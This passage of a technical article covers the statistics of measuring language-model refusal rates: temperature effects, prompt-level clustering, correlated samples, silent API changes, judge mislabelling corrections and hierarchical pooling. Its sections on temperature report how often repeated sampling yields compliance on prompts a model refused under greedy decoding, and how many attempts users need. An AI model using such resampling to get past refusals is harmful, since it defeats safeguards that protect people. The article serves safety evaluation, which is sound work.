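| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% |
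| Either of these, or an incoherent response | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma's failure rate differs by 14 percentage points between the first two definitions. With 9,000 responses to these prompts, the standard error is less than half a percentage point if the responses are independent. Gemma fails about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS under the first definition, 11 times as often under the second and 2.5 times as often under the third.

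The paper's text and table define the categories slightly differently. In the text, the narrowest definition covers only responses labelled harmful, while the table's caption also includes responses that are both harmful and incoherent. Such responses were rare, so the choice of definition barely changes the numbers, but anyone repeating the calculation would have to guess which one to use.

None of these rates is exactly one minus a refusal rate, because the "safe" label covers helpful answers to legitimate questions as well as explicit refusals. The judge is also instructed to treat a safe or academic response to a harmful request as a failure if it contains no explicit refusal, even when it gives no harmful guidance.

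Broadwater argues that ordinary benchmark testing hides failures, because Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 with three samples per prompt but failed 19.5% of the time with 100. The number of samples can't explain most of that gap. The scoring rule gives 1 point for a safe response, half a point for a missing refusal and 0 for anything worse, so the labels from the 100-sample test give an average score of about 0.88. Both tests used the same prompts at temperature 0, so their average scores should be close. Instead, they differ by about 0.10, which is about six standard errors even with only three samples per prompt. This suggests that the tests differed in some other way, perhaps in how the judge applied the labels.

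### The effect of temperature

Larsen found that labels varied more at higher temperatures, where sampling is more random. With five seeds at each setting, the share of prompts whose label changed rose from an average of 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
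| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The changes at temperature 0 come from rounding differences and inconsistent judging. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found a smaller effect in repeated runs with greedy decoding. Only 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels changed from run to run, although just 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, so most differences in wording don't affect whether the model refuses.

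Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures on seven open models. They sampled each of 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, with ten seeds at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They mainly wanted to test a method that preserves refusals, but their results for ordinary sampling are also useful. The table shows how many of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

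| Model | Temperature 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The largest model, Qwen3.8 27B, was among the less consistent, so size alone doesn't make refusals stable. The temperatures are not fully comparable between models, because the rule for removing unlikely tokens before each draw also differed. With Llama's default rule, 99.97% of its responses at temperature 2.0 were degenerate text, so Howard and colleagues gave it a stricter one. Reports of refusal rates should therefore include the token-removal rule along with the temperature.

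A higher temperature can also raise the refusal rate on a prompt that the model normally answers, as in the earlier example of two possible openings. Howard and colleagues selected prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, where extra randomness can only lower the rate. Increases and decreases can partly cancel in an average over many prompts, so the average may change little even when the rates on individual prompts change a lot. In Broadwater's main test, the average failure rate changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three of the models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, possibly because some responses were too incoherent to help.

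The results of Howard and colleagues also varied more between seeds than they would under independent sampling. On one set of 967 prompts at temperature 2.0, Gemma 4 E4B kept an average of 86.3% of its refusals. If the responses to different prompts were independent, the figure for a single seed would have a standard deviation of at most 1.1 percentage points, but the reported value is 5.1. One possible cause is that all prompts in a run shared a seed, so the same random numbers could push many responses in the same direction. This would not bias the ten responses to any one prompt, which came from different seeds, but it would make an average over prompts much less precise than the number of prompts suggests. Testers who set seeds can avoid this by using different ones for each prompt.

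### Most refusal rates are close to 0% or 100%

The data from Howard and colleagues can also show how refusal rates are spread across prompts. At temperature 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat its greedy refusal in about 1.3% of samples. If every prompt had that same rate, about 12% of prompts would have at least one such response in ten samples. The actual figure was 3.2%, so the lost refusals were concentrated in a small group of prompts. The other models for which Howard and colleagues give enough detail follow the same pattern:

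| Model | Samples that did not repeat the refusal | Prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten | Expected if all prompts had the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 3.2% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.9% | 10.5% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.6% | 10.9% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.0% | 14.2% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5% | 17.2% | 43% |

(The first column combines the results from three prompt sets and includes any incoherent responses.)

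Dividing the first column by the second gives 28% to 41%, so a prompt that produced any non-refusals typically produced them in about three or four of every ten samples.

Broadwater's results with three samples per prompt also fit this pattern. The average failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures. If every combination failed 14.4% of the time, only 63% would have had no failures. If each combination either always or never failed, 85.6% would have had none. The observed value is much closer to the second case, as expected at temperature 0.

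In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of prompts received the same label all 20 times, another 18% had 16 to 19 matching labels, and the remaining 14% had a more even mixture. The size of this last group depends on the choice of prompts. Larsen used direct requests from well-known benchmarks, and most of the requests were clearly harmful. A set of copyright requests would have had far more prompts with mixed labels.

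In a small sample, a prompt with a refusal rate close to 0% or 100% can look as if its rate is exactly 0% or 100%. For example, a prompt with a refusal rate of 98% has a 67% chance of producing 20 refusals in a row. Angell and colleagues found many prompts with rates close to, but not exactly, 0% or 100% only by sampling each prompt thousands of times.

Selecting prompts by their results in a small sample can also distort estimates of risk. Larsen calculated how many attempts a user would need on average to get full compliance, using only the 454 combinations of prompt and model that had produced it at least once. The median was 2. However, a prompt that the model answers 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of showing any compliance in 20 samples, so the calculation leaves out most of the prompts that would take a hundred attempts.

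The clustering means that no single sample size suits every prompt. Twenty samples are a reasonable first look, because they will almost always reveal a prompt with a true rate between 20% and 80%. What the tester should do next depends on the result:

- If all 20 responses are refusals, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. This settles the majority question, but showing that the compliance rate is below 1% would take 299 samples without a single compliance.
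- If 10 of the 20 are refusals, the interval runs from 30% to 70%. Getting within 10 points takes about 93 samples, and even then the majority label may remain unclear.

Smaller samples are common in studies that cover many models. Weidener and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 141 prompts at temperature 0.7, and found average refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. That is enough to separate models with such different averages. But a prompt with a true refusal rate of 90% has a 59% chance of being refused all five times, so the design can't reliably identify which prompts get mixed responses.

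A prompt's wording also only weakly predicts whether it will need more samples. In Larsen's data, requests with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" tended to get more consistent labels, while requests with several sentences tended to get less consistent ones. A statistical model using eight such features ranked a randomly chosen unstable prompt above a stable one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tester could use such a model to choose which prompts to sample first, but it would miss too many unstable prompts to replace sampling.

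## Dependent samples and misclassified refusals

Every interval so far assumes that the samples are independent, share one refusal rate p, and are labeled correctly. But a service can return related responses or change during a test, and judges mislabel some responses. Drawing more samples in the same way often doesn't fix these problems.

### Related samples and the design effect

The simplest kind of dependence is duplication. If a service answers a repeated prompt from a store of earlier responses, 20 requests might return only 4 different responses, with 5 copies of each. The tester then has 4 samples rather than 20. Reusing seeds has the same effect. Exact copies of a long response at temperature 1 are a strong sign of duplication, but identical short refusals are weaker evidence because stock phrases can match by chance. Many providers cache the processed prompt to save computation.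 This is harmless because the model still draws a new response.

Dependence can also be partial. Suppose a tester draws n samples in blocks of m, such as one block a day, and the labels within a block have a correlation of ρ. Each label then varies together with the other m − 1 labels in its block, and the variance of the observed rate becomes

p(1 − p)/n · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise estimate. The table shows this adjustment for a result of 15 refusals in 100 samples, drawn in five blocks of 20.

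| Correlation within a block | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 9.3% to 23.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 84 | 8.9% to 24.2% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 51 | 7.7% to 27.2% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 21 | 5.3% to 35.6% |

A correlation of 0.05 is hard to notice in the data, but it cuts the effective sample size almost in half. If each block were 20 copies of one response, the correlation would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 5.

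Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation, but warns that temporary server conditions or rate limits could make the responses correlated and the intervals too narrow. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ρ for repeated refusals, so testers have to check each new dataset for dependence.

### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

In theory, repeated requests at temperature 0 should give identical responses. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why they often don't. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The article shows that the calculations that generate text still give exactly the same result when a server repeats them on the same set of requests. The variation is therefore mostly not caused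 by parallel parts of a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the set of requests in the batch changes. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the scores the model computes for each token depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response can then diverge.

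To measure the effect, He asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After He replaced the calculations with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the time to generate 1,000 responses from 26 seconds to 42.

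The size of the effect varies between models. In Larsen's test at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B repeated identical responses far more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. For both models, the labels were much more stable than the texts. Larsen suggests rerunning the test with software settings that force deterministic operations. If He's explanation is right, those settings would not be enough, because they make a calculation repeatable but don't fix the batch size.

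Greedy decoding also measures something different from the refusal rate at a higher temperature. It shows whether the model refuses when it always chooses the highest-scoring token, and for most prompts that result is the same every time. It can miss a refusal that is fairly common at temperature 1, as in the earlier toy example. If greedy responses to a prompt do vary, the share of refusals measures how often server conditions lead the model to refuse. Twenty requests sent at the same moment may share those conditions, so their results can be strongly correlated.

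Rounding matters much less at ordinary temperatures, where the randomness of sampling far outweighs it (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). A tester who wants to know how often users will see a refusal should therefore sample at the temperature users get.

### Routing and silent updates

Two requests to the same model name can reach different systems. According to Chauvin and colleagues, providers commonly spread successive requests over different graphics chips, and some might quietly switch to a lighter model when traffic is high. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also mentions routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers.

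Routing requests between model versions can make a confidence interval invalid, depending on how the service assigns them. Suppose one version refuses a prompt 5% of the time, another refuses it 25% of the time, and each handles half of the requests. If the service picks a version at random for every request, the labels are still independent, and each has a 15% chance of being a refusal. The usual interval is then valid, but it estimates the refusal rate of the mixture rather than that of either version.

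If the service instead uses one version for a whole day at a time, labels from the same day are correlated. The correlation, ρ, is the variance of the refusal rate between days divided by p(1 − p), which here is 0.01/0.1275, or 0.078. Five days of 20 samples each have a design effect of 2.5 and an effective sample size of 40. Drawing 1,000 samples a day, or 5,000 in total, raises the effective sample size only to 63. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of days divided by ρ, or about 64, however many samples the tester draws each day. Getting past that limit requires testing on more days.

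Models can also change permanently during a test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent a one-letter prompt, "x", and recorded the probabilities that the service reported for the first token of the response. These probabilities fluctuate between requests, so the researchers looked for shifts in their averages. They detected 2.2 changes per service per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. At the higher rate, a 30-day test would have about a 17% chance of including at least one change, and a one-day test less than 1%.

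Many of these changes may have no effect on refusals, but a change to the system prompt can shift the refusal rate strongly. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt.

### Checking for dependence and drift

A tester can guard against these problems when planning the test:

- **Interleave the requests.** If the test compares two prompts, alternating between them means that a change in the service affects both. Running one prompt on Monday and the other on Friday would mix up the prompts with the days.
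- **Decide what period p describes.** To estimate the current rate, draw all the samples quickly. To estimate an average over a month, spread them over many days.
- **Keep a log.** For each response, record the time, the full text, the settings, the provider and any version identifier that the service returns. Use a dated version of the model where one exists, although Chauvin and colleagues point out that users can't easily confirm that it stays the same.

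Comparing blocks of samples after the test can reveal drift in the refusal rate. Suppose a prompt gets 3 refusals in the first 50 samples and 12 in the last 50. A permutation test shuffles all 100 labels many times and counts how often the two halves differ by at least 9 refusals. Here that happens in 2.3% of shuffles, so a constant refusal rate is not a very plausible explanation. The tester should report the two halves separately and check the log for a cause.

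A small difference between blocks is weak evidence that nothing changed. If the refusal rate rose from 10% to 20% halfway through 100 samples, the test would detect it less than a third of the time. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring is far more sensitive, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices. But it needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned them. It detects any change in the model's output, so the tester would still need new samples to find out whether the refusal rate changed.

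### How judge errors change the observed rate

Two numbers describe how well a judge recognises refusals. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as something else. The responses that the judge labels as refusals are the real refusals it catches plus the other responses it gets wrong, so the labelled rate is

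q = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model refuses a prompt 1% of the time, and the judge has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The judge correctly labels 0.95% of all responses as refusals and wrongly labels another 1.98% as refusals. The measured refusal rate is therefore about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the apparent refusals are mistakes.

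More samples make misclassification more misleading in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong rate. The Wilson interval is 2.0% to 4.1% with 29 labelled refusals in 1,000 samples and 2.6% to 3.3% with 293 in 10,000, and both intervals exclude the true rate.

| True refusal rate | Labelled rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 15% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 48.5% |
| 99% | 94.1% |

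The error is small for middling refusal rates because false positives and missed refusals nearly cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that they cancel exactly at one rate, which is 29% for this judge. The labelled rate is too high below that point and too low above it. When refusals are rare, almost all of the error comes from false positives. When the model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, almost all of it comes from missed refusals, which make a compliance rate of 1% look like 5.9%.

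If a judge mislabels 2% of non-refusals as refusals, trying to show that a refusal rate is below 1% by drawing 299 samples with no refusals is also very unlikely to work. Even if the model never refused, the judge would label all 299 responses correctly only 0.2% of the time.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, solving the equation above for p removes the bias:

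p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which medical researchers have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the 1% example, it gives (0.0293 − 0.02)/0.93, which equals the true rate of 1%. When 3 of 20 responses are labelled refusals, it lowers the estimate from 15% to 14%, which is trivial compared with an interval more than 30 points wide. When none of the 20 are, it gives −2.2%, which the tester would report as zero.

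*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With these values, the formula corrects a labelled rate of 5% to 2.1% and 8% to 5.7%, but leaves 20% almost unchanged.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of the judge's error rates. In the 1% example, if the tester believed that the false-positive rate was 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected refusal rate would be 1.5%. A belief of 2.5% would give 0.5%, and one of 3% would give a negative number. An interval therefore has to include the uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues use this variance for the corrected rate:

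[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real refusals and non-refusals that humans labelled to check the judge. Drawing more samples shrinks only the term with n. When p is 1%, the term with m₀ matters far more than the term with m₁, so most of the human labelling should go to non-refusals.

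The denominator is the square of Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected estimates become unstable when J is small.

Fiedler also warns against using a judge's error rates on one model's responses to correct another model's results. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Sharing one set of error rates in that subject led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A judge that recognises one model's stock refusals could similarly miss another model's more indirect ones.

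### How much judges disagree

Larsen's two judges chose among three labels and agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. Because each judge labelled most responses as refusals, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The judges' kappa was 0.62, which researchers conventionally call substantial.

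Disagreements between two judges change the estimated refusal rate unless they cancel out, and in Larsen's data they don't. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 2,520 responses as refusals that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not, while the reverse happened for 203 responses. If Claude's labels were all correct, Llama would have a false-positive rate of 37% despite the high overall agreement. Larsen has no human labels for these responses, so the data can't show which judge is more accurate.

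A judge can also give different labels to the same response. Larsen looked at prompts where all five greedy responses were identical, so any change in the label had to come from the judge. Claude gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Judge noise therefore explains at least 9 of the 81 prompts on which Qwen's label changed at temperature 0. Across all temperatures, Claude gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen responses. This again suggests that error rates measured on one model don't apply to another.

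Claude ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the noise. Running the judge at temperature 0, or taking the majority of several labels for each response, would reduce random errors but not systematic ones, such as always labeling a warning as a refusal.

### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference, a method that statisticians introduced in 2023, corrects a judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels a large set of responses. Humans and the judge both label a smaller set, drawn at random from the same source. The estimate is

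judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the small set − human rate on the small set)

Suppose the judge labels 293 of 10,000 responses as refusals. In another 1,000 responses, it labels 29 as refusals, and humans label 10 of those 29 and no others. The judge's rate on the smaller set is 1.9 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 2.93% − 1.9% = 1.03%. The approximate 95% interval is 0.1% to 1.9%.

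The 1,000 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 1.0%, with an interval of 0.4% to 1.6% from the same kind of approximation. Adding 10,000 judge labels therefore made the estimate less precise. The judge makes about two mistakes for every real refusal, and random variation in those mistakes makes the corrected estimate vary too.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight, usually between 0 and 1, based on how well they predict the human labels. In the 1% example, the best weight is about 0.3. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the original method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

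Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if refusals are more common in the human-labelled set than in the test, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. This matters when refusals are rare, because a tester may have to collect real refusals from other prompts to measure the judge's sensitivity at all. But the assumption of equal error rates is then doubtful, for the reasons Fiedler gives.

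### The case against raw judge scores

Arawjo, who built prediction-powered inference into evalstats, argues that researchers should never run statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores, however well the judge agrees with humans. In simulations with yes-or-no labels, a judge biased towards one of the groups under comparison led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, even with a kappa of 0.81.

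Arawjo also gives an example with real data. Six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. A standard test on the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters' scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the judges' result was not significant either. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random choices of essays to label, and 5.0% of them gave a significant result, which is the expected false positive rate.

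These examples compare essay scores between groups instead of estimating one refusal rate. But the same problem would arise for a tester comparing two models' refusal rates if the judge recognised one model's refusals more easily. For a single prompt, the 1% example shows the danger without a simulation.

### How many human labels rare refusals need

Chen and colleagues' variance formulas give the number of random human labels each method needs. The table assumes the same judge as before (95% sensitivity and 98% specificity) and unlimited judge-labelled responses.

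| Method | ±1 point at a true rate of 1% | 20% relative standard error at 1% | ±5 points at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 380 | 2,480 | 384 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 880 | 5,750 | 60 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 770 | 4,980 | 53 |
| PPI++ | 270 | 1,730 | 52 |

At a refusal rate of 50%, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of six or seven. At 1%, the two simpler corrections need about twice as many human labels as using human labels alone, and PPI++ needs only about 30% fewer. These figures rely on a normal approximation and are optimistic for rare refusals, since 270 random responses would include only two or three real refusals.

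Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using only if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4. For this judge, it is 0.87 at a refusal rate of 50% but only 0.30 at 1%. A judge validated on a balanced set of refusals and answers can therefore help little on a prompt that the model almost never refuses.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which is too few here because this judge has a 54% chance of making no mistakes on 30 random responses. Prediction-powered inference would then treat the judge as perfect and leave the estimate near 2.9%. When the judge and the human labels agree perfectly, Arawjo suggests adding two invented responses to the labelled set, one a false positive and one a missed refusal, so that the interval allows for some error.

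When refusals are rare, it is more efficient to have humans read every response that the judge labels a refusal, which removes all the false positives. In 2,500 samples at a true refusal rate of 1%, they would read about 73 responses, of which about 24 would be real refusals. The judge would miss about one more refusal if its sensitivity really is 95%.

The judge's sensitivity is harder to check. If humans also read a random 300 of the other 2,427 responses and find no refusals, the exact upper bound on the share of those 2,427 that are missed refusals is 1.0%, or 24 responses. The total could then be as high as 48 refusals in 2,500, or 1.9%, before allowing for sampling error. To rule out so many missed refusals, the tester has to read more of the remaining responses or test the judge on known refusals that closely resemble this model's.

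## Hierarchical models that pool prompts

Testers usually run a whole set of prompts, often with only a few samples of each. The results from the other prompts can make the estimate for one prompt more precise. This requires a hierarchical model, which describes how refusal rates vary across prompts as well as how responses vary within a prompt. Such a model lowers the average error over the set, but it can make the estimate for an unusual prompt much worse.

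### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 prompts 5 times each and counts 50 refusals in the 500 responses. On one prompt, A, the model refused 2 times out of 5.

With no pooling, the tester uses only prompt A's samples. The estimate is 40%, and the Wilson interval runs from 11.8% to 76.9%. With complete pooling, the tester assumes that all 100 prompts have the same refusal rate and estimates it from all 500 responses. The estimate is 10%, and the interval runs from 7.7% to 12.9%. This interval is narrow only because of the assumption that all prompts share one rate. That assumption conflicts with the experiments on real models, where most prompts had rates near 0% or 100%.

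Partial pooling gives an estimate between 10% and 40%. Moving the estimate below 40% is reasonable because small samples produce extreme results by chance. If every prompt had a true rate of 10%, about 8 of the 100 would still show two or more refusals in 5 samples. How far to move depends on how much the true rates vary between prompts, which can be estimated from the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending evaluations early, adds that partial pooling gives more stable estimates for the whole group, particularly when some prompts have many more samples than others.

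### The beta-binomial model

The simplest hierarchical model for refusals has two levels:

1. Each prompt's refusal rate p comes from a beta distribution with mean m and concentration κ (kappa), which is Beta(κm, κ(1 − m)) in the earlier notation.
2. Given p, the number of refusals x in n samples follows the binomial distribution.

The concentration describes how similar the prompts are. The standard deviation of the true rates across prompts is

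√( m(1 − m) / (κ + 1) )

If the mean refusal rate is 10%, the standard deviation across prompts is 17.3 percentage points when κ is 2 and 6.5 points when κ is 20. When κ is 2, about 47% of prompts have a refusal rate below 1%, and a few have very high rates. When κ is 20, only 1.5% of prompts are below 1%.

The update works as it does for a single prompt with a beta prior, except that m and κ come from the other prompts instead of the tester's judgement. The posterior for a prompt is Beta(κm + x, κ(1 − m) + n − x), and its mean is

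(κm + x) / (κ + n)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prompt's observed rate, with weight n/(κ + n), and the overall mean m, with weight κ/(κ + n). For prompt A, it is (0.2 + 2)/7, or 31%, if κ is 2, and (2 + 2)/25, or 16%, if κ is 20. The 95% credible interval at κ = 20 is 4.7% to 32.4%, less than half as wide as the interval without pooling.

| Refusals | Observed rate | Estimate if κ = 2 | Estimate if κ = 20 |
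|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 5 | 0% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| 2 in 5 | 40% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
| 3 in 20 | 15% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| 8 in 20 | 40% | 37.3% | 25.0% |
| 40 in 100 | 40% | 39.4% | 35.0% |

(All estimates assume an overall mean of 10%.)

The other prompts supply a beta prior, which counts as κ extra samples of prompt A. However many other prompts a tester runs, they add at most as much information as 20 more samples of prompt A when κ = 20, or two more when κ = 2. Pooling therefore helps most when a prompt has few samples and collecting more is expensive.

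### Estimating the concentration

A rough estimate of κ comes from the spread of the observed rates. If all prompts have n samples, the variance of their observed rates is

m(1 − m)/n · [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)]

The term in brackets is the design effect again, with prompts as the blocks and a correlation of 1/(κ + 1). In the example with 5 samples per prompt and a mean of 10%, the standard deviation of the observed rates would be 13.4 points if all prompts had the same true rate, 14.6 points if κ were 20, and 20.5 points if κ were 2. So 100 prompts are enough to detect a small κ easily, but not to reliably distinguish a κ of 20 from no variation in the true rates. With only one sample per prompt, n − 1 is zero and the data contain no information about κ.

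Maximum likelihood uses the whole pattern of counts instead of just their variance. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, average the binomial probability over the beta distribution, which gives

P(x) = C(n, x) · B(κm + x, κ(1 − m) + n − x) / B(κm, κ(1 − m))

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density add up to 1. Multiplying these probabilities across all prompts gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the m and κ that maximise it. A few extreme prompts can settle the matter. With a mean of 10%, the chance that the model refuses a given prompt all 5 times is about 1% if κ is 2 but only 1 in 7,000 if κ is 20. One such prompt among 100 is therefore strong evidence for a low κ.

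Plugging in the best values of m and κ ignores the uncertainty about them, so the resulting intervals are somewhat too narrow when there are few prompts. A fully Bayesian model instead gives m and κ priors. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, do this for a benchmark of image tasks. They give each task its own accuracy and use exponential priors, each with a mean of 10,000, for the two parameters of the beta distribution to allow a wide range of values.

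That prior would be a poor choice for a small refusal test. It gives κ only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being below 100, so with few prompts it would push the hierarchical model towards complete pooling. This is less of a problem for the image tasks if each has many test items.

Longjohn and colleagues also give an example in which a hierarchical model detects a difference that the bootstrap misses. On a task with 200 questions, model A has a true accuracy of 50% and model B has 52.5%. Both have 50% on two much larger tasks. The bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, while the hierarchical interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favour. But the hierarchical model's priors carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and were centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B. Because the priors already favoured B before any data were collected, the example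 provides little evidence of what pooling alone can achieve.

### Models on the log-odds scale

A common alternative to the beta distribution uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), also called the logit of p. In a logit-normal model, the log-odds of refusal vary across prompts according to a normal distribution:

logit(pⱼ) = μ + σ · zⱼ

Here pⱼ is the refusal rate of prompt j, μ is the average log-odds of refusal, σ is the standard deviation of the log-odds across prompts, and zⱼ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Suppose μ corresponds to a refusal rate of 10%. If σ is 1, 95% of prompts have rates between 1.5% and 44%. If σ is 3, that range widens to between 0.03% and 97.5%.

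The posterior has no simple formula, so software approximates it by drawing thousands of random values. But the hierarchical model is easy to extend with terms for the topic, the language model or the system prompt. It then becomes a generalised linear mixed model, called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, such as the difference between two language models, with random effects, such as the variation among prompts.

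*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluations, and recommends it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In the paper's first worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). The overall estimate was halfway between these two accuracies, whereas a simple average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning.

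Luettgau and colleagues point out that these intervals are much wider than the usual standard errors, but that comparison is misleading because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. The ordinary 95% interval for coding would be 44.2% to 49.8%, almost the same as theirs. With more than a thousand responses per group, partial pooling has hardly any effect, so this example doesn't test the method on the small samples for which they recommend it. It also uses only one response per question, so it can't separate variation within questions from variation between them.

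Testers who adapt the published model for refusals should change its prior on the standard deviation between domains, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. At a typical value of 0.1 and an average refusal rate of 10%, 95% of prompts would have rates between 8.4% and 11.9%. Real prompts vary far more than that, and with only 5 samples each, the data might not overcome the prior. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, in which the tester simulates rates from the priors alone to see whether they look plausible.

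The largest application of these methods here is NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which fitted generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It estimated accuracy over all questions similar to those in the benchmark, not just the ones it contains. The estimates were close to simple averages, but in many cases the intervals were narrower. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

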